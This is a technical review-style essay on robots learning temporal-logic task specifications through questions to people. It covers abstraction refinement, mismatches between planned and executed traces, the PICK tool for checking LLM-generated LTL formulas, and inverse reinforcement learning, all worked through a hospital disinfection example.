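Mattila and colleagues prove that if the task is achievable from a region in the pessimistic graph, a controller exists for every point of that region in the real system. If the task is not achievable from a region in the optimistic graph, no controller exists. The algorithm concentrates on dividing the remaining "maybe" regions more finely.

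The same idea would give a query learner three possible results. If the pessimistic graph contains a distinguishing trace, the robot can perform it. If the optimistic graph contains none, the learner can safely discard the rival. If only the optimistic graph contains one, the result is inconclusive, and the learner has to refine the regions along that trace.

Suppose the hospital robot has a wide turning circle and can enter the ward through the extra door only from the eastern half of a. The optimistic graph has an edge from a to c, but the pessimistic one doesn't, so the trace {a}{c} is undecided. The learner then splits a into western and eastern halves. If the robot can reach the eastern half from anywhere in the western half, the pessimistic graph contains a route from the western half through the eastern half to the ward, and the learner has an executable query.

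This route produces {a}{a}{c} because both halves have the same label. If the learner's traces start a new set only when a proposition changes, the learner should merge the repeated sets before evaluating a formula such as X c.

Task-guided refinement is an established technique. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) describes it as refining a coarse initial model step by step, using both the dynamics and the specification. A query learner would use the two candidate formulas instead of the specification.

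DeCastro and colleagues instead put a regular grid over the robot's possible states. For grid spacing η and time step τ, a command can lead to any grid point within

(η/2)·e^(Lτ) + η/2

of the predicted position, where L measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories can drift apart. They treat the choice among these grid points as an opponent's move. They also enlarge every region the robot must avoid, and shrink every region it must be in, by the distance it can travel in one time step. This serves the same purpose as the margin for sampled trajectories.

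The grid spacing affects which queries the learner can find. With η = 20 cm, τ = 0.1 s and L = 1 per second, the next grid point may be 21 cm from the predicted position. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs another 10 cm of margin for its movement between samples. A drive from a to c that passes 30 cm from b can therefore count as a possible visit to b, and the learner may wrongly report that it has no reliable query. Halving the grid spacing reduces the 21 cm to about 11 cm, so the same drive no longer counts as a possible visit. But it quadruples the number of grid positions on a flat floor, and the number of grid points grows faster still if the state includes heading and speed.

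### The planned trace and the trace the nurse saw

The robot may complete a query but produce a different trace from the one the learner planned. In the hospital with the extra door, suppose the new opening is where all three rooms meet. The learner plans {a}{c} to separate F c from F(b ∧ F c). The robot turns too wide and clips a corner of b before entering c, so the executed trace is {a}{b}{c}.

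The nurse's rule is F(b ∧ F c). She sees the robot pass through b on its way to the ward, and she accepts. If the learner attaches her answer to the planned trace {a}{c}, which does not satisfy the formula, it deletes her rule even though she answered correctly.

As with tracking errors, the remedy is to evaluate the candidate formulas on the logged trace. Both accept {a}{b}{c}, so her answer rules out neither, and a learner that checked the log first would not have queried her.

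However, this works only if the propositions in the log mean the same as they do to the nurse. She may not think that a wheel crossing the corner of a room counts as disinfection:

| Nurse's view of the crossing | Verdict | Effect if the learner records {a}{c} | Effect if it records {a}{b}{c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts as a visit to b | Accept | Deletes F(b ∧ F c), her rule | Deletes nothing |
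| It doesn't count | Reject | Deletes F c | Deletes both formulas |

In the second row, the planned trace happens to be closer to what she judged. Recording the log leaves the learner with no candidates, which at least shows that something is wrong.

Sakçak and colleagues have a general condition for this problem. Let T be the set of complete runs that count as success, and let c be a function that discards some of the detail of each run. The task is well-posed under c if

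c⁻¹(c(T)) = T,

so that no unsuccessful run looks the same as a successful one once the detail is gone. Turning a drive through the hospital into a list of rooms is such a function. A proper disinfection and a clipped corner both become {a}{b}{c}, although the nurse accepts one and rejects the other. No formula over a, b and c can then express her rule. The model needs a new proposition, such as one that becomes true once the robot has spent 30 seconds in b.

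The log can also miss the crossing if it happens between two samples. The log would then show {a}{c}, and the learner would still delete the nurse's rule. If it is unclear from the log whether the robot entered b, the learner should evaluate the formulas on every trace consistent with the log, and ask only if they all separate the candidates in the same way.

### Actions that need preparation

Ignored durations can change a trace in the same way. Let k mean that the robot's camera is on, and suppose the candidates are

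F c ∧ G(c → k) and F c ∧ G ¬k.

Suppose one candidate formula requires the camera to be on whenever the robot is in the ward, and another forbids using the camera at all. If the model assumes the camera starts instantly, the trace {a}{c, k}, in which the robot enters the ward (c) with the camera on (k), satisfies the first formula and violates the second. But if the camera takes five seconds to start and the robot switches it on at the door, the executed trace is {a}{c}{c, k}, which violates both. A nurse who wants the camera on may reject this execution because the camera came on too late. If the learner records this as a rejection of the planned trace, it deletes the first formula, which is the correct one.

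The robot could instead switch the camera on before leaving a, producing {a}{a, k}{c, k}, which separates the candidates as intended. To find this trace, the planner needs the camera's start-up time.

Hofmann's thesis is about this kind of planning. One of his robots needs its camera to find a workpiece, but the camera can interfere with a light barrier on the machine, so it should be on only when needed. Another has to calibrate its arm before using it, and because the arm swings around during calibration, the robot must calibrate before it drives up to an obstacle. A conventional low-level controller receives one instruction at a time, so when the instruction to grasp arrives, it may be too late to calibrate safely.

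Hofmann represents the camera and arm as timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks, and adds rules that link them to the high-level actions. He then fills in the missing actions by one of two methods. The more general method constructs a controller that follows the program and satisfies the rules whatever the environment does. He proves that an algorithm can always decide whether such a controller exists, but the method does not scale well. The faster method makes simplifying assumptions and uses existing tools to search for a path through the timed automata. A query generator could use this method to check whether a symbolic trace leaves enough time for the required preparations.

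### Trying a trace, failing and searching again

Instead of perfecting the model in advance, the learner can correct it when a query fails. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit use a loop of this kind to repair tasks that a robot cannot perform with its existing skills:

1. A symbolic search suggests how to change one or more skills, for instance by sending the robot through a different square.
2. A neural network learns trajectories that follow the suggestion and stay close to the original skill.
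3. The system samples trajectories and checks whether at least 90% of them pass through the right regions in the right order. It also checks whether the robot can follow them.
4. If either check fails, the system forbids the moves that failed and returns to the symbolic search.

In a demonstration of the loop, a two-armed Baxter robot had to move a block back and forth across a table without passing over a phone in the middle. The first suggestion was to move the block behind the phone. A suitable path existed for the block, but the arm would have hit the robot's body. The system ruled out the two moves involved, and the next suggestion, which took the block in front of the phone, worked.

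In a second demonstration, a wheeled Jackal robot had to patrol and visit one of two places depending on a person's input. The first suggestion changed two skills, but for one of them the system found no trajectories that met the 90% threshold. It kept the other change, searched again and completed the repair with a second version of the same skill.

For queries, the symbolic search would look for a distinguishing trace, and a motion planner would try to turn it into a trajectory. If the hospital has a 70 cm opening between a and c and the robot is 80 cm wide, the search returns {a}{c}, but the planner finds that the robot doesn't fit. The learner then removes the moves between a and c in both directions and searches again. The remaining graph is the hospital without the extra door, so the search finds nothing and the two formulas are equivalent for this robot.

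The learner has to remove the impossible move, not just the failed trace. If it forbids only {a}{c}, the search can keep returning longer traces that begin with the same impossible move, such as {a}{c}{a} and {a}{c}{b}, without end.

The loop must end if every failure removes at least one move, nothing puts a move back, and each planning attempt has a time limit. The hospital with the extra door has six moves, counting each direction separately, so the loop can fail at most six times. This argument doesn't directly cover Pacheck and Kress-Gazit's loop, and they don't prove that it ends. When their search changes a skill, it adds moves that lead into the changed part without checking them against the forbidden list, so a forbidden move can reappear and fail again.

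Splitting regions may never end, because a continuous space can always be divided further. The usual solution is to set a smallest region size and treat anything still unclear at that size as undecided. Splitting is still the right response when a move works from some points but not others, or when two moves work separately but not in succession. For instance, a robot may be able to drive from a to b and from b to c, but enter b too fast to turn toward c. Removing either move would also rule out slower drives that work.

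A learner that removes moves too readily may exclude some that the robot can make. The 80 cm robot cannot fit through a 70 cm opening, but the Jackal's failed skill shows only that 100 rounds of training with one particular setting found no suitable trajectories. Another setting might have worked. If a learner removes such a move and then finds no distinguishing trace, it may discard the nurse's rule as equivalent to another formula. It should therefore keep one list of moves it has proved impossible and another of moves it has merely failed to perform, and treat two formulas as equivalent only if no trace distinguishes them once the moves on the first list are removed.

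The log is also needed after a successful repair, because with a 90% threshold, up to one trajectory in ten may still take the robot through the wrong regions.

### Asking the person about the environment

If a robot's model includes a door that doesn't exist, a failed attempt to use it can reveal the error. Failed attempts can't reveal a real door that the model omits, but a person who knows the building could point it out. Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, built a system that asks people about the environment instead of the task. The user gives a robot an instruction in English, such as to sort coloured cubes into bins, and the system translates it into temporal logic. If the robot cannot guarantee success, the system works out how the environment could prevent it, derives an assumption that would rule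 this out, and asks the user to confirm that assumption. This repeats until the robot has a working controller or the user has rejected every suggestion.

A specification learner could do something similar before it sets aside a rival formula. In the hospital without the extra door, it could add one possible door at a time to the model and search again. A door between a and c would distinguish F c from F(b ∧ F c), so the learner would ask the nurse whether the robot can ever go directly from a to the ward. If she says no, it can treat the formulas as equivalent. If she says yes, it still has to check that the robot fits through the door, because she knows less about the robot than about the building.

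## PICK and the case for showing behaviour the robot cannot perform

Most of the learners so far try to keep impossible behaviour out of their queries, but PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout) has no environment model and draws its queries from the whole specification difference. Prasad, Austen and colleagues designed it for people who get a formula from a language model and cannot tell whether it means what they asked for (*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*).

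### Votes on sampled traces

*Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, uses the requirement "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". The correct translation is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r). Another candidate, r ∧ F G ¬r, holds when red is on at the start and at some point goes off for good. A trace where red is on for only the first two steps satisfies only the incorrect formula, while a trace where red is on only at the second step satisfies only the correct one. A person can judge whether each trace meets the requirement without reading either formula.

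PICK works as follows:

1. A language model turns the description into several candidate formulas, typically about four. Developers can add variants that contain known misconceptions about temporal logic.
2. PICK groups candidates that are equivalent on all traces.
3. It compares the remaining candidates in pairs. For A and B, it samples traces from L(A) ∩ ¬L(B) and L(B) ∩ ¬L(A), where ¬L(B) is the set of traces that violate B.
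4. It shows two traces side by side, and the person accepts, rejects or marks "unsure" for each.
5. It applies each answer to all the candidates. An accepted trace gives an upvote to every candidate that allows it and a downvote to every candidate that forbids it. A rejected trace gives a downvote to every candidate that allows it, and the others get nothing.

Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and the winner needs at least one upvote. In pilot rounds, a single downvote was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate. Raising the threshold to two reduced this by 27% on average. PICK can still end with no candidates, which indicates that either the list was bad or the user's answers were inconsistent. If the user then rewords the description, PICK applies their earlier answers to the new candidates.

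In the hospital without the extra door, PICK could compare F c with the stricter F(b ∧ F c). It could show the nurse {a}{b}{c}, which both allow, next to {a}{c}, which only F c allows. If she accepts the first and rejects the second, F c gets its first downvote. A second rejection, perhaps of {a}{c}{b}, eliminates F c. But nothing in the procedure stops PICK from choosing {a, c}, which would put the robot in two rooms at once.

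### Fifty novices and three coloured lights

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on LTL with 50 people recruited online, who were familiar with Boolean logic but were not expected to know LTL. The participants judged traces of an instrument panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The candidate formulas came from two earlier studies, one of them *Little Tricky Logic*, in which people trained in LTL had tried to translate the same requirements, so they included mistakes that trained people make as well as the correct formula.

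| Requirement | Candidates | Median judgements, all participants | Median judgements, those who got the correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on exactly once | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Red is on for zero or more steps, then off for good | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The novices ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56.0%). The trained people in the earlier studies had written a correct formula in 43.3% and 44.0% of theirs. The only individual requirement on which the novices did significantly better was "exactly once".

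This comparison favours PICK, because the novices had the correct formula on their list and the trained people had to write it. The LTL study had no group that chose from the list without seeing traces, but similar studies on access-control policies and regular expressions did include such a group. For one access policy, 40% of the people who chose without seeing examples were correct, compared with 66% and 70% in the two groups that used PICK. Judging examples therefore probably helps, but 44% of the novices' attempts at LTL still failed.

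The study provides little evidence about impossible scenes. Any of the three lights can be on or off at any moment, so the panel could show every trace.

### A dialogue system that knows the map

An earlier system from Brown University, where PICK was also developed, shows people trajectories on a map. Danas, Nelson and colleagues designed it to help a robot recover when it mistranslates a spoken or typed command, and describe it in *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery*. Their neural network's most likely translation into LTL was correct for 78–80% of unseen commands. The correct translation was among its ten most likely 98–99% of the time, so the robot needs a way to choose among the ten.

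It does this with Alloy, a program that searches for examples satisfying logical constraints. The constraints include the candidate formulas, the robot's environment and its possible movements, so the questions take the map into account. For the command "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1", one candidate formula is (¬room1) U landmark1 and another is (¬landmark1) U room1, which swaps the two places. On the map used, landmark 1 is inside room 1. Alloy finds trajectories that satisfy only the second formula and proves that none satisfy only the first. A sampler without the map could have shown the robot at landmark 1 but outside room 1.

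For more than two candidates, Danas and colleagues add "soft" constraints, which the solver satisfies where it can. These lead the solver to a trajectory for each formula that satisfies as few of the other formulas as possible. With ten translations, this takes 3 to 20 seconds on an 8 × 8 grid, and 1 to 2 seconds if the model leaves out the individual grid squares.

Danas and colleagues expect the complete system to reach 94–99% accuracy, but they tested its parts separately and never ran it on a robot. In their test of human judgement, 100 online workers each decided in 38 cases whether a trajectory satisfied a command. They excluded the 36% who scored below 68% as probably not genuine, and concluded that genuine users are right 75–100% of the time. Excluding people for low scores is bound to inflate that result.

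The 94% also seems to be calculated as if questions could only help. It is roughly the 80% of commands that were already correct plus three quarters of the other 19% in which the right formula is on the list. But the robot doesn't know which translations are wrong. If it asked about every command and relied on one answer that is right 75% of the time, it would choose the correct formula in about 0.99 × 0.75 = 74% of cases, below the 80% it gets without asking.

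### A new door in the hospital

Danas and colleagues observe that many of the ten translations are equivalent in a given environment, and they count this as an advantage because it shortens the search. In the hospital, the same equivalence causes problems.

Suppose the nurse wants the robot to disinfect before it enters the ward, F(b ∧ F c). While the only route to c runs through b, Roy and Huang's learner cannot distinguish this rule from F c, and it returns F c because it is shorter. The robot still disinfects before every delivery, as the nurse wanted. Later, the hospital adds a door between a and c and updates the planner's map. The new route takes one move instead of two, so the planner sends the robot straight to the ward without disinfecting.

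The mistake goes unnoticed because the new route satisfies the stored formula, and the formula is still consistent with every answer the nurse gave. Roy and Huang's guarantee also still holds, because it covers only the environment in which the learner searched. One correct answer about {a}{c}, a trace that was impossible at the time, would have ruled out F c before the robot made its first delivery.

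The environment can also change when a hospital group copies the formula to a robot in another building, which is probably more common than renovation. In either case, a hidden difference between two formulas can appear only if the new environment allows traces that the old one didn't, as it might after a door is added. Locking a door only removes traces, and if L(E′) ⊆ L(E), two formulas that agreed on all of L(E) also agree on all of L(E′).

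### Rebuilding the maze

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from its behaviour. Usually several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons for this. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, for example when they differ only in their units. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as harmless. Its counterpart for formulas is a pair like F p and (F p) U p, which agree on all traces. Other reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment at hand but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. This is experimental unidentifiability, and the two hospital rules are an example.

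In one illustration, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and how the two rewards compare.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any environment needs only on the order of log(d/ε) of them to find the rewards of d states to within ε, up to a change of units. The experimenter first finds the best state through a knockout tournament, in which the agent chooses between pairs of states and the winners advance. A second tournament finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent.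 Each environment tests many states at once, so finding the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01 takes about 21 environments.

They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could change a 10 × 10 maze only by placing walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With the best single maze, the error on the worst-estimated square was above 5. After 25 mazes chosen to be informative, it was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

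This supports asking about other floor plans, and the choice of floor plan evidently matters too. But Amin and Singh's agent acts in each new maze, and they assume it acts optimally, whereas the nurse has to imagine the new hospital.

### Objections to impossible scenes

She may not be good at that, and if she answers "no" only because the robot can't perform the trace, PICK may delete the right formula. PICK's two-vote rule protects against slips, but she is likely to repeat this misunderstanding because every trace that separates F c from F(b ∧ F c) is impossible in the current building. If 30% of nurses consistently misread such scenes, two votes would still delete F c for 30% of those who want it. If each vote instead had an independent 30% chance of a slip, two votes would delete it only 9% of the time.

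She may also have no settled opinion on whether the robot should pass through the disinfection room, since nobody needs to decide that as long as it has to. If asked, she may make up an answer on the spot. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) says that labelled examples are often error-prone and may fail to capture intent even for ordinary programs, and proposes multiple-choice questions instead.

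Drawing the missing door into the scene would make the question clearer but give the user more to take in. Prasad and colleagues left the database language SQL out of PICK for a similar reason. An SQL query has meaning only relative to a database, so the user would have to judge the query and the database together.

The number of questions also grows, although Roy and Huang's tests suggest that the increase is small. Prasad and colleagues warn that many questions tire people and lead to errors, even if each question is simple. PICK took 8 to 13 judgements for a handful of candidates, largely because it eliminates a formula only after two downvotes and the studies required four upvotes for a winner.

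A stronger objection is that many of the differences will never matter. The robot cannot be in two rooms at once, even after a renovation, so asking the nurse about {a, c} wastes her time whatever she answers.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, measured what a learner gains by ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour. Their users draw rules on the map of an industrial site, such as one-way roads and areas to avoid. The robot has to learn how much each rule matters, expressed as the time saving that would justify breaking it. The cost of a path is

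C(P) = φ · w + t,

where t is the travel time, φ counts how far the path violates each rule, and w contains the unknown weights. Two sets of weights are equivalent if the same path is optimal for both, and all the weights equivalent to a given one form its equivalence region. The robot shows the user its current path next to an alternative and asks which is better.

Wilde and colleagues compared two ways to choose the alternative. One reduces the total volume of plausible weights, like the "maximum volume removal" method for pairs of trajectories. The other eliminates as many equivalence regions as possible, weighted by their probability. In simulations with 26 to 52 rules, eliminating regions found the user's best path within 30 questions in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for reducing volume. When simulated users gave a wrong answer 20% of the time, the figures were 42% and 20%. Regions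 differ greatly in size, so removing a large volume may still leave most of the possible paths.

Those trials each had one start and one goal, and the regions depend on both. Suppose the hospital robot can cross a waiting area in 40 seconds or go round it in 60, and crossing carries a penalty of w seconds. It will go round whenever w is above 20, so w = 30 and w = 90 are equivalent for this trip. On another trip, crossing still takes 40 seconds but going round takes 120, so a robot with w = 30 crosses and one with w = 90 goes round. A learner that stopped once it knew w was above 20 would have to guess which route to take on the second trip, just as Roy and Huang's learner would have to guess after the new door opened.

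*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to several trips. The learner also chooses which trip to ask about, favouring the one with the largest possible improvement. In a study with real users, the revised rules improved the robot's performance by 14% on average within 20 questions. The learner ignores differences that affect none of the trips on its list, which is a sensible middle course but makes its success depend on the list. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work on inferring rewards aimed to reproduce good behaviour in the environments the learner had seen, not to generalise to new tasks.

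### Asking about changes that could happen

A specification learner can combine the two designs by asking about feasible traces before infeasible ones. If the assumptions of Roy and Huang's theorem hold, the formulas left after the feasible questions all agree with the target on every feasible trace. An answer about an infeasible trace can then only affect which of these formulas the learner picks. If the nurse misunderstands the scene in such a trace, the behaviour that counts as acceptable in the current building stays the same. PICK lacks this protection because it mixes feasible and infeasible traces from the start.

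The learner can then ask about impossible behaviour only when a realistic change to the building would make it possible. One set of constraints describes what no renovation will alter, such as the fact that the robot is in exactly one room at a time. Another describes the current doors, and the learner relaxes it by adding doors that builders could plausibly put in. LtlTalk's solver already treats the map as an unknown, but it can choose any map that its general rules allow.

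Ten possible doors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 floor plans, but the learner needs to search only the one with all ten doors. Adding a door never removes a trace, so this plan contains every trace of the other 1,023. If no trace in it separates two formulas, no trace in the other plans will either. If the search finds a separating trace, that trace may go through several doors that nobody will build. A search that penalises each new door will find the least speculative question. The plan shown to the nurse can mark any new door as an assumption.

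Whether the question is worth asking depends on how likely the change is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hospital adds the door while the robot is in service, and the learner assigns equal probability to F c and F(b ∧ F c). Keeping F c without asking carries a 2.5% risk that the robot will skip a required disinfection. Avoiding that risk seems worth half a minute of a nurse's time. The case for asking is much stronger if there is a planned renovation or a second building with a known floor plan. The nurse is the better person to ask about the behaviour, but questions about such plans are better put to the hospital's building manager.

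If nobody knows what might change, the learner can return all the formulas that remain equivalent, together with the map on which they agree. PICK already keeps groups of equivalent formulas so that the user can choose the clearest, though its formulas agree on all traces. The robot can then satisfy all the returned formulas at once. In the hospital without the extra door, this restricts the robot no more than satisfying one of them would.

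When the builders add the door, the robot's old routes still satisfy the whole set, so it can keep disinfecting before it enters the ward. The door also makes the trace {a}{c} feasible, so the learner can query the nurse about a route the robot can now demonstrate. Until she answers, the only drawback is that the robot may take an unnecessary detour.

This fallback can fail if the builders also remove a door. On the original map, the same set includes F(b ∧ X c), which requires the robot to enter the ward directly from the disinfection room. If the hospital opens the door between a and c and bricks up the one between b and c, no route satisfies that formula. The robot then has to stop or drop a rule that the nurse may have wanted, unless someone can ask her first. The set may also contain hundreds of formulas, as in Roy and Huang's tests. Storing them takes little memory, but a planner that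 has to satisfy them all might be slow. The learner could give the planner only a few that forbid the most new behaviour and keep the rest for when the map changes.
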